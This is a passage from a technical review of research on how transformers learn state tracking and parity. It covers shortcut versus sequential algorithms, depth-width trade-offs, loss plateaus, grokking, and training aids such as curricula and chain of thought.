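The sequential algorithm produces all the answers with 99 combinations. The doubling shortcut needs 573, nearly six times as many, because in each layer most positions combine two stretches, but it has about a fourteenth of the serial depth. A preference for low depth would therefore favour the shortcut over the sequential algorithm, and a preference for little total work would do the reverse.

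Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can track any finite automaton over T symbols with log₂T layers, rounded up. Some automata need even fewer. One layer is enough for the light switch, because attention can count the presses by averaging over all earlier positions at once, and the feedforward part then works out whether the count is odd. Two layers are enough to track a walker on a row of squares who stays put when a step would run into the wall, however long the sequence of moves. The first layer adds up the moves, and the second finds the last time the walker was at a wall and counts from there.

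A second theorem extends this to all *solvable* automata, which break down into counters that wrap around like a clock and memory cells that the input can overwrite. For these automata, the number of layers depends only on the number of states, though the required width can be enormous. Shuffles of five objects do not break down this way. No transformer of fixed depth and moderate width can track them at every length unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different.

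### What training finds

These theorems prove that shortcuts exist but do not establish whether gradient descent can find them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, 20 times for each combination. They drew new 100-symbol sequences throughout training and measured accuracy as the share of positions where the network gave the right state. On every automaton, the best run at some depth scored above 99 per cent.

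| Automaton | States | Fewest layers for a best run above 99% | Median accuracy at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of brackets, nested up to four deep | 31 | 1 | 98.8% |
| Light switch | 2 | 2 | 83.0% |
| Walker on nine squares | 9 | 2 | 100% |
| Even shuffles of five objects | 60 | 7 | 77.2% |
| Even shuffles of four objects | 12 | 10 | 74.1% |
| All shuffles of four objects | 24 | 13 | 91.0% |
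| All shuffles of five objects | 120 | 13 | 91.2% |

An *even* shuffle is one that an even number of swaps can produce. If a 16-layer network applied one shuffle per layer, it would be right at about 16 of the 100 positions, plus a few more by chance. The best 16-layer network reached 99.9 per cent accuracy on shuffles of five objects, so it must have used a shortcut. Liu and colleagues did not identify the shortcut in most cases. In a network trained on the walker, they found attention heads that picked out the last visit to a wall, as in their two-layer construction.

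The results do not simply follow the theory of which automata need the most depth. Shuffles of four objects and shuffles of five both needed 13 layers, although only the shuffles of four are solvable. The even shuffles of four objects needed more layers than the even shuffles of five, which contain them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger set may be easier to train on because its 60 possible labels give the network more information per example than the smaller set's 12. If so, the extra layers helped the network learn the task but were not needed to run the solution.

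Training was also unstable. Accuracy sometimes fell as training went on, and results varied widely between runs. With nine layers, the best run on shuffles of five objects reached 86.3 per cent, while the median was 40.1 per cent. Adding layers did not always help. On three light switches tracked together, the best accuracy fell from 99.9 per cent with three layers to 80.6 per cent with 16.

*Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) reports similarly mixed results for automata that attach numbers to their transitions. Training found accurate solutions for more than half of the automata, but for others it found none, even at the greatest depth tested. Neither the number of states nor the alphabet size explained the difference.

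### Unusual counts, longer inputs and scratchpads

A shortcut can match the sequential algorithm on typical inputs and still fail on others. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the light switch task with 40 symbols per sequence, half of them presses on average, so a sequence usually had between 14 and 26 presses. When they changed the share of presses at test time, accuracy fell sharply. The network had probably learned to count the presses and memorized which counts are odd, a method that fails for counts that were rare in training. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a memory after each symbol, made no mistakes.

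The transformers also failed on sequences longer than those in training, partly because the higher position numbers had not appeared in training. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped considerably but did not solve the problem.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers to use the step-by-step solution. They gave the network a *scratchpad*, in which the correct state follows each input symbol during training. At test time the network writes each state itself and reads it back before the next symbol, so each pass has to apply the rule only once. They also added a *recency bias*, which gives more attention to nearby positions. With both changes, the transformer was accurate on unusual counts and on longer sequences.

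The scratchpad alone did not improve performance on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can ignore the written states and compute the same parallel shortcut from the input symbols. The result is weak evidence against a preference for solutions that need little computation in each pass, because looking up the previous state and applying the rule once should take less computation than counting all the presses, and the network could implement either. However, the failure does not show directly which solution the network used, since unfamiliar positions could also have caused it.

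*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes another way to obtain a step-by-step rule, which is to train a small recurrent network alongside the transformer to predict the transformer's next internal state. On even shuffles of five objects, with training sequences of 12 symbols, the recurrent network still worked on much longer sequences, but the two-layer transformers did not.

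### Two mechanisms for tracking shuffles

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects to find out which shortcuts networks use. Most of their tests used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers.

Li and colleagues first worked out what different algorithms would look like inside a network. If the network applies one shuffle per layer, a linear probe should read the right state at one more position after each layer. If it combines neighbouring stretches of shuffles, the number of readable positions should double with each layer. A fixed-depth solution would make all positions readable at the same layer. They also used patching to see how far the first shuffle's effect had spread by each layer.

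The networks consistently fell into two groups. Some used the *associative* mechanism, the doubling method described above. The others first computed the *parity* of the combined shuffle, which is odd if producing it takes an odd number of swaps. The parity depends only on how many odd shuffles the sequence contains, so a network can find it in a few layers, just as it does with the light switch. Knowing the parity rules out half the possible orders, leaving 60 of the 120 for five objects. The network then finds the right one by combining stretches of shuffles. Only the networks that computed parity first had early attention heads that attended mainly to odd shuffles.

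Li and colleagues found no evidence that networks track state step by step or use a fixed-depth solution. The second finding is more informative, because a fixed-depth solution exists for three objects. A network can first work out the parity up to each position, then add up rotations whose direction depends on that parity. Both rounds are a form of counting, so this solution should need fewer layers than the doubling method. If training strongly preferred low serial depth, we might expect networks to learn it. They may not have because it is harder for gradient descent to find.

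The two mechanisms differed from early in training. Associative networks learned the parity and the full state together, over longer and longer stretches of the input. The other networks learned the parity for all 100 positions first and the full state only later. After 10,000 steps, Li and colleagues could tell which mechanism a network would end up with. The associative networks generally learned faster, reached a lower loss and did better on longer sequences. Early success with parity therefore seems to have been a handicap, much as learning the first-line rule was in variable binding.

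Small differences in training, sometimes only the order of the data, could decide which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they had already trained on ordinary text and the parity mechanism if they had not. Model size made little difference.

Li and colleagues could also influence which solution the networks learned by giving them a preliminary task. When they first trained networks to predict the next symbol in artificial documents where some shuffles tended to occur together, all of them became associative. When they first trained networks to predict parity, the networks went on to use parity, including Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. Training first on random symbols had no effect. The main task and the computation each solution required were the same in all these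 experiments, so the networks' starting point must explain the different outcomes.

### Depth, width and what training can find

A network with too few layers can sometimes make up for it with width, but the price rises quickly. In Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, the task is to combine k elements of a group, such as shuffles or turns of a clock hand. A two-layer network has to combine all k at once. Its neurons add up their inputs and raise the sum to a power, which produces the required product along with many unwanted terms. For two numbers, a pair of neurons can cancel the unwanted terms:

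(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

For k numbers, the same trick takes about 2^k neurons. Marchetti and colleagues calculate that a network adding k numbers on a clock with p hours needs

(k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊p/2⌋

neurons, where ⌊p/2⌋ is p/2 rounded down. On a ten-hour clock, that is 480 neurons for five numbers, 28,160 for ten and about 55 million for twenty. The formula roughly matched the widths at which their trained networks succeeded. A recurrent network avoids this growth by combining one element at a time in k steps, and a deeper network avoids it by combining pairs in log₂k layers.

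Their theory may also explain why some of Li and colleagues' networks learned parity first. A two-layer network that starts with very small weights learns the task in separate components, as with the waves in modular addition, and tends to learn components described by fewer numbers first. For shuffles, parity is the simplest component that carries any information, because it needs only one number, +1 or −1. With five objects, the other informative components each need at least a four-by-four table. When the network has to combine five shuffles and the encoding treats all components alike, the theory predicts that parity's learning signal is 16 times as strong as the next component's. Nobody has extended the theory to transformers, and it does not explain why other networks learned parity and state together. But it shows how a network could learn a simple feature first because its signal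 is strong, regardless of how much computation it requires.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) measures the trade-off between depth and width in trained transformers, using even shuffles of five objects and sequences of up to 1,024. If n is the last position at which a network is at least 95 per cent accurate, the best runs follow two formulas:

layers = 4.8 · log₂n − 15.8 (at width 512)

n = 7.2 · log₂(width) − 41.7 (with six layers)

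Doubling n takes about five more layers, whereas doubling the width lets the network reach only about seven positions further. A network of width 512 needs about 16 layers to reach position 100. A six-layer network would need a width of roughly 840,000, though this extrapolates far beyond 1,024, the largest width tested. Liu and colleagues needed only seven layers for the same length, perhaps because their sequences used just three shuffles, which made it easier for a layer to handle several shuffles at once.

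The best runs show what training can achieve, but a typical run may do much worse. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, note that proofs about logarithmic depth concern whether a solution can be constructed, not whether a network can learn it. Marchetti and colleagues say the same about their own constructions for deeper networks. They have some evidence that recurrent networks learn a similar solution, but leave open when training steers transformers towards a shortcut. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) finds that known limits on what transformers can express do not explain which automaton tasks transformers can generalize to longer inputs.

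Shortcuts can be hard to find too. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies the composition of k functions, which transformers can also do with logarithmic depth. If learners that rely on averages, as gradient descent largely does, see only the final answers, the number of examples they need grows exponentially with k. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the correct state after every symbol, so the networks could learn the first few states easily and build on them. When the researchers hid more of the states, transformers did much worse on shuffles of five objects, while the LSTM remained accurate.

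### Why the missing sequential solution is weak evidence

In most of these experiments, the transformers had too few layers to run the sequential algorithm. Li and colleagues' models had 12 layers and read 100 shuffles, and Liu and colleagues' deepest networks had 16 layers for 100 symbols. The experiments therefore don't show that transformers tend to learn shortcuts when they could also learn the sequential algorithm.

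Mozer and colleagues explain that a transformer has to represent each updated state at least one layer above the previous one, so a long enough sequence of updates runs out of layers. Running the same layers several times only postpones this. To apply an arbitrary rule indefinitely, the model needs later positions to have access to what the upper layers computed at earlier ones. Training then has to process the sequence in order, which loses much of the transformer's speed.

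The first few positions do not provide a fair comparison either, even though a 12-layer network could track the first ten shuffles one at a time. Li and colleagues' networks apparently combined stretches there too, but the same weights handle every position, so a network that has learned the doubling method for position 100 can use it at position 10 without learning anything more.

In a fairer test, a 24-layer network might track sequences of 12 shuffles. The sequential algorithm would take about 12 layers and the doubling method four, so both would fit. But an ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so the sequential algorithm would need about three times as many copies of the weights that combine two shuffles. Weight decay would then favour the doubling method even if depth itself did not matter. A *looped* transformer, which applies the same weights in every pass, would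 largely avoid this problem.

The experimenter would also have to match the two solutions' search difficulty. One way is to measure how long each solution takes to learn when the other is ruled out. For example, letting each position attend only to itself and its immediate neighbour rules out the doubling method. The experimenter could then adjust the training until the two times are about equal.

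Finally, training would have to continue well past convergence, with some networks starting from the sequential algorithm and others from the shortcut, and with no restriction on attention. Drift only towards the shortcut would be evidence of a preference for low depth, while drift only towards the sequential algorithm would suggest a preference for less total work. Since both solutions are right on every input, the experimenter would have to track the change with probes and patching rather than accuracy.

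### Experiments with room for both solutions

No published experiment meets all these conditions, but a few come close. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), a looped transformer tracks shuffles of five objects with one pass per symbol, which gives it enough depth for the sequential algorithm, but it does not become fully accurate. Enough depth therefore does not guarantee that training will find an algorithm, and a deep network could lack one because it is hard to find.

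In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 shuffles of each sequence, then on 25, 50 and finally all 100. The standard GPT-2 has 12 layers, enough to track 10 shuffles one at a time, so the models could use the sequential algorithm at first. Two models ended up with the associative mechanism and three with parity, about the same split as without the gradual start. The two mechanisms became distinguishable only when the sequences grew from 25 to 50 shuffles. Any model that had tracked the first 10 step by step would have had to change its method by then, so the final result does not show which method the models used at the start.

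*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) tests a longer version of induction. In the sequence "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, which is the answer for one hop. The second hop starts from that b, finds the b before it and gives the letter that follows, c. Transformers with two to six layers were trained on zero to 16 hops. Three layers were enough for two hops, four layers for four hops, five for eight and six for 16. In the six-layer network, attention heads in each successive layer reached further back, up to eight hops at once, much as in the doubling method.

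A six-layer network also has enough layers to solve tasks of up to about five hops by following one hop per layer. But each network was trained on all the tasks together, and the 16-hop task needs a shortcut. Once the network has learned to jump several hops at once, it can use that ability on the short tasks too. A six-layer network trained only on tasks of up to five hops would give a better comparison.

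In sorting, by contrast, the networks have layers to spare. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), some four-layer transformers needed only one attention layer and others needed several. The experimenters counted a set of layers as unnecessary if the network still sorted at least 99.9 per cent of sequences correctly without it. The starting weights influenced which solution a network learned, and only networks that used more than one layer could sort longer lists than those in training.

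If training strongly favored low depth, all of these networks should have learned the one-layer solution, which was available and accurate on the training lengths. The starting weights influenced the outcome, which suggests that it depended instead on how hard each solution was to find. A weaker preference for low depth might appear only later in training, so the next step would be to keep training the networks that use several layers and see whether they gradually come to rely on one.

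## Experiments that make the general solution easier to find

Several groups have tried to make the general algorithm easier to find. If their help removes the delay without changing how much computation the algorithm takes, the delay came from the difficulty of finding it. This doesn't follow if the help also shortens the computation or changes what training rewards. Even when it does follow, training could still favor one solution over another, but too weakly to cause a delay.

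### Attention as the bottleneck

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on several tasks, mainly a moving-window sum. The network reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16. It must copy the first number, then add each later number to the one before it, modulo 17. If the list begins 3, 5, 16, the answer begins 3, 8, 4, because 5 + 16 = 21 and 21 − 17 = 4.

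The main transformer had one layer and one attention head. It trained on fresh examples at every step and without weight decay, so neither memorisation nor a penalty on weights can explain its plateau. Gopalani and Hu also left out *softmax*, the function that normally turns attention scores into shares adding up to one, because other researchers had attributed plateaus to it.

In the finished network, the head attends to the two numbers that each sum requires, and the rest of the network adds them. During the plateau, the network copies the first number correctly but gets most of the others wrong, and it tends to repeat the same number. An untrained network rarely does this, but after about 50 training steps, roughly 80 per cent of outputs match the output that follows. The internal states at different positions also become nearly parallel. Their average *cosine similarity* is about 0.95,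 where 1 means that two lists of activations point in the same direction.

The network learns repetition easily. When the task was only to repeat the first number 16 times, the loss had no plateau. But repeating a number also takes less work than adding pairs, so both explanations predict that the network learns repetition first.

To follow the hidden progress, Gopalani and Hu measured how much of the attention was already in the right places:

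attention progress = total attention on the right positions / total attention on all positions

This share rose from near 0 to near 0.8, much more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably while the loss hardly changed.

They then tested whether slow attention was causing the plateau by changing the attention on the right positions. When they multiplied it by 10 from the start, the network learned sooner, and the similarity between positions peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. Multiplying by 10 from step 25, 50 or 75 also helped. When they multiplied by 0.2 or 0.5 instead, the plateau and the repetition lasted much longer.

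In a second experiment, they copied parts of a trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining parts from random weights. When they copied the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each symbol and position) and the attention weights, the new network learned quickly and without a significant plateau. When they copied only the feedforward part, or only the embeddings and output layer, the plateau remained.

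In each of these cases, the finished network does the same sums in one layer, so a preference for low depth or little computation does not predict the difference. Training was slow because the network took a long time to learn where to attend. But because the copied weights were frozen, the experiment cannot show whether training would have kept the right attention pattern if those weights had been free to change.

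Gopalani and Hu found similar plateaus with ordinary softmax attention, with plain gradient descent, and in networks of up to six layers. They also looked for the same symptoms in real language models by giving copies saved early in training 100 multiple-choice science questions and letting them write eight tokens (words or pieces of words) in reply. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the similarity between positions started at 0.4 to 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many replies just repeated one token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Large models therefore go through a similar repetitive stage, but Gopalani and Hu didn't alter the models' attention in these checks, and it may not have been the bottleneck there.

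### Why attention may have to wait

Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention is slow to learn. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, propose an answer based on a simpler task, in which a one-layer transformer has to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol. The network has to discover which symbol matters. Its output is

f = Σ β_i · γ_i − 1,

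where γ_i is the share of attention on symbol i and β_i is that symbol's output weight. A positive output means yes.

If all the output weights are equal, the sum is an average of equal numbers, so moving attention from one symbol to another changes nothing and the gradient for the attention weights is exactly zero. If the target symbol instead has an output weight of 2 and the others have 0, raising the target's share of attention from a quarter to a half lifts the output from −0.5 to 0, so the gradient pushes attention toward the target. Attention can therefore start to improve only after the output layer has learned something about which symbol matters.

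Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that the network can learn the task if the output layer trains for one step, then attention trains for one step, and then the output layer trains further. If attention starts uniform and its step comes first, the network fails for at least one choice of target symbol, however long the output layer trains afterwards. In experiments with 50 symbols, accuracy averaged 100 per cent when the output layer trained first and 76 per cent when attention trained first. When both parts trained together, as is usual, attention began to change noticeably around step 31 and had nearly stopped changing by step 127.

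Training the output layer first worked as well as ordinary training on five of the six tasks Han and Ghoshdastidar tried. The exception was recognising strings that contain both of two target symbols, for which the network had four attention heads. On that task, training the output layer first reached 93 per cent accuracy, training only the attention reached 94, and ordinary training reached 99. They suggest that with several heads, some output weights happen to favour a target symbol from the start, so attention immediately gets a useful signal.

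Their equations contain no penalty for computation, yet attention still learns late. They suggest that the same mechanism may help explain the abrupt learning that Gopalani and Hu observed. One of Gopalani and Hu's results fits this explanation poorly. A network that starts with an already trained feedforward part should give attention a useful signal early, but theirs still had a plateau. This may be because its embeddings were new and random, so the feedforward part received its inputs in an unfamiliar form.

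### Supplying the partial products of a parity

On sparse parity, where a guess with even one input missing is no better than chance, an experimenter can help by showing the network the partial products. If the hidden inputs are numbers 3, 8, 20 and 41, the training text continues after the list of signs with

x₃, x₃x₈, x₃x₈x₂₀, x₃x₈x₂₀x₄₁,

where the last item is the answer. Such written intermediate steps are called a *chain of thought*.

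Each item equals the previous one multiplied by a single new input. If the network already has x₃x₈, it only needs to find the input that turns this product into the next item. Multiplying by input 20 gives the right answer every time, while multiplying by any other unused input gives it half the time. With 100 inputs, the network makes four choices among 100 candidates instead of one choice among 3.9 million sets of four. Each correct choice also lowers the loss immediately, even if the others haven't been made yet.

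In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a one-layer transformer with 100 inputs could not learn parities of four or more inputs within 10 million examples without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, it learned parities of every size tested between 20 and 100, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the size.

Wen and colleagues also trained transformers repeatedly on the same 10,000 examples of a smaller task, the parity of 6 inputs out of 20. Without the chain, most of the networks learned the task within 1,000 epochs, while 5 epochs were enough with it. In a similar run without the chain, on 50,000 examples, attention became concentrated on fewer positions while the loss was still flat, and the loss dropped once all the heads had become selective. When they trained the same network on a million examples, it failed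 to learn and its attention stayed spread out, although the solution would have been the same.

However, the chain adds a pass at run time for each partial product, so a bias toward little computation per pass could also explain the faster learning. Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can compute the parity without the chain for certain sizes of hidden set. The extra passes are therefore not needed to compute the parity at those sizes, but the proof does not rule out that they affect training.

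*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) provides a better comparison. The task had 64 inputs, of which 8, 16 or 32 mattered, and a one-layer transformer combined the inputs in pairs, then combined the results in pairs, and so on. Two versions of the model applied this layer to their own output equally often, 31 times for a parity of 32. Training graded one version only on its final answer. It graded the other on every intermediate product and supplied the correct earlier products to work from, though at test time this version had to compute them all itself.

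The version graded only on the answer settled at an output near zero, halfway between +1 and −1, and stopped improving. Using several layers instead of repeating one did not help. The version graded on every product learned the task within the 350 epochs of training. Both versions had the same number of passes, so the extra serial computation alone could not have caused the difference.

Here too, partial products shrink the search. The first round requires finding the right pairs among 2,016 possible pairs of inputs, rather than the right 32 of 64 inputs among about 1.8 billion billion possible sets. Kim and Suzuki prove that with enough examples, a single large gradient step can find all the pairs. The model's feedforward part makes this easier because it is already designed to turn the average of two signs into their product.

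A third version had to work from its own intermediate products during training. Its early mistakes spoiled the later steps, and its final answers never improved, although it was graded on the same products. It succeeded when Kim and Suzuki added a filter that blocked each round until the previous one was producing useful results. The filter didn't change which products the model had to learn, so it must have helped by making them easier to learn.

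### Starting with mostly positive inputs

An experimenter can also help the network by choosing its inputs, without showing it any partial products. If a list of 100 signs contains only one −1, the parity is −1 when that sign is in the hidden set and +1 when it is not, so a single example shows whether that input matters.

More generally, let μ be the average value of each input. Across many examples, the covariance between input i and the label, a measure of how far they vary together, is

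μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) if input i is relevant, and 0 if it is not.

With balanced inputs, μ is 0 and no single input is correlated with the label when k is 2 or more. With μ = 0.98 and k = 5, each list of 100 inputs contains one −1 on average, and the covariance between a relevant input and the label is about 0.037. Gradient descent can then identify the relevant inputs one at a time.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, used this in a *curriculum*, or training on easier examples first. Their dataset mixed a few of these mostly positive lists with many balanced ones. The curriculum network trained on the mostly positive lists alone until its loss was low, then on the whole dataset. The comparison network trained on the whole dataset from the start.

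For the parity of 5 inputs out of 100, about 100,000 lists were enough with the curriculum when 1 per cent of them were mostly positive, so the first stage used only about 1,000 lists. Ordinary training needed up to a million lists when mostly positive ones were rare. Larger hidden sets made ordinary training harder but had little effect on training with the curriculum. When half of the lists were mostly positive, the curriculum gave no benefit and increased the number of training steps, presumably because ordinary training already received a strong signal.

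Abbe and colleagues also prove that the curriculum can reduce the number of training steps. When each example is a list of d inputs and very few examples have mostly positive inputs, a two-layer network can learn the parity in about d steps with the curriculum. Without it, a network of similar size needs at least about d² steps if the parity has six or more inputs and training uses a slightly noisy form of gradient descent.

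Both networks have the same architecture and must eventually compute the same product on the same data. In the first stage, the curriculum network can get the right answer on lists with at most one −1 by adding up the relevant inputs, without any rule for larger numbers of −1s. The curriculum still shortened training as a whole. If a preference for simple computation caused the usual delay, we would expect the network to be slow to replace the addition rule once the balanced lists arrived.

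### Shortening the delay in grokking

*Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) found that a good input representation can nearly remove the delay in grokking. On addition modulo 113, a network that received each number as an unrelated symbol memorised first and generalised much later. When it received the numbers as the sines and cosines used in the wave method, it memorised and generalised at the same time. These inputs give the network part of the algorithm in advance, so the experiment does not isolate the search for the algorithm.

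GrokTransfer trains a small network until it begins to generalise, then uses that network's learned embedding to start a larger one. For an 8-layer transformer learning modular addition, training the small network took 2.8 seconds and the large one 71, compared with 393 seconds for training the large network from scratch. This reduced the total time by a factor of about five. The method also removed the abrupt jump to generalisation when the task was to compute the parity of 3 inputs out of 40.

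The small network can help without solving the whole task. In one example, the label is the product of two signs, and the network also receives almost 80,000 irrelevant inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that a network with three ReLU neurons cannot exceed 75 per cent accuracy, because it needs a fourth to handle all the sign combinations. It can still learn which inputs matter. Under simplifying assumptions, a larger network that starts from what the small one learned can fit the training data and generalise almost perfectly after one step.

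GrokTransfer moves part of the search to the small network, which has its own delay before generalising. When Xu and colleagues transferred the embedding before the small network had begun to generalise, the large one did not generalise well either. Without the transferred embedding, the large network had the same examples and could have learned the same features, but it took longer to generalise because learning them in a large network was slow.

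Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, sped up training without a second network. At every step they added a multiple of the average recent gradient to the current one:

new gradient = current gradient + λ · (average of the last w gradients)

Differences between batches largely cancel in the average, like the random jitter in sparse parity, while any consistent push remains.

On multiplication modulo 97, a two-layer transformer normally took 39,890 steps to generalise. With λ = 5 and w = 100, it took 2,940 steps, or 1,920 if the change began only after the network had memorised its training set. Adding a little weight decay made generalisation about 50 times faster than in the original run when measured in steps, but about 20 times faster in computing time, because each step took longer. Training on the average alone did not work.

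The speed-up without weight decay suggests that the ordinary gradient already contained a weak but steady push towards the general solution. However, the accelerated network may not have reached the same solution as the ordinary one. Its weights ended up about 16 times closer to their starting point than the ordinary network's did. Lee and colleagues describe this as a different, nearer optimum, and the two networks may use different circuits.

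Xu and colleagues compared GrokTransfer and Grokfast on modular addition with a two-layer transformer. Test accuracy reached 95 per cent 46 epochs after training accuracy did with GrokTransfer, and 1,119 epochs after with Grokfast.

### Holding back an early pattern in a language model

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that held back an early solution instead of helping a late one. The experiments used BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. In ordinary training, some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical links, such as that between an adjective and its noun. This pattern appeared abruptly between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, as the loss fell steeply, and the model's scores on grammar tests jumped soon afterwards.

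Chen and colleagues added a penalty on attention between grammatically linked words. With the penalty, the loss dropped earlier, at around step 6,000, which suggests that the model had found another strategy. They compare this strategy to a *bag-of-words* model, which uses all the words in a passage regardless of how close they are to the missing one. It was less successful in the long run. After 100,000 steps, the loss was 2.02, compared with 1.77 without the penalty, and accuracy on the grammar tests was 67 per cent, compared with 74.

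Removing the penalty after 3,000 steps gave a loss of 1.75, slightly lower than ordinary training, although the advantage faded later. Grammatical attention also appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. But when the penalty lasted much longer, grammatical attention never jumped as it usually does, even after the penalty was removed, and the loss stayed higher.

The alternative strategy presumably needs as much computation with the penalty as without it, yet it emerged earlier when the penalty suppressed its competitor. This is consistent with strategies competing during learning, as in variable binding, where an early rule seems to have removed the errors that would have trained a better one. The missing jump after a long penalty also fits this explanation, since training did not find grammatical attention even though it would have lowered the loss. However, nobody measured how much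 computation either strategy needs, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training prefers the one that needs less.

### When an aid also changes the preference

An intervention can change which solutions training favours as well as how easily it finds them. The penalty on BERT, for example, deliberately discourages one kind of attention. Other aids can do this less obviously. Multiplying attention by 10 lets a network reach the same attention pattern with smaller weights, which could matter if training favours small weights. Grading every partial product rewards each step of a long computation, so it might overcome a preference against long computations that would otherwise have caused a delay.

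Kim and Suzuki's comparison rules out the version of this objection that says the network learned faster because each pass had less to do, but not the version about rewards, because the partial products were graded until the end. Kim and Suzuki could test the second version by grading only the final answer once the network had learned the task, then checking whether it still produced the partial products.

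The curriculum on parity avoids the objection best. By the second stage, both networks have the same architecture, data and loss, and the aid is gone. A preference strong enough to delay the general solution in ordinary training should still delay it in that stage. Training stopped soon after the loss became low, so a slow drift back towards less computation remains possible. But on parity, a simpler rule that ignores any relevant input would raise the loss on balanced lists, so even a fairly strong preference might not produce such a drift.

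GrokTransfer comes close to meeting the same standard. All the weights can change after the transfer, but the method builds the large network's embedding from two smaller tables and keeps this restriction throughout training. Gopalani and Hu's transplant would meet the standard if they unfroze the attention weights after the rest of the network had learned the task. Further training on lists where a simpler attention pattern also gives the right answers would then show whether the network keeps the more complicated pattern.
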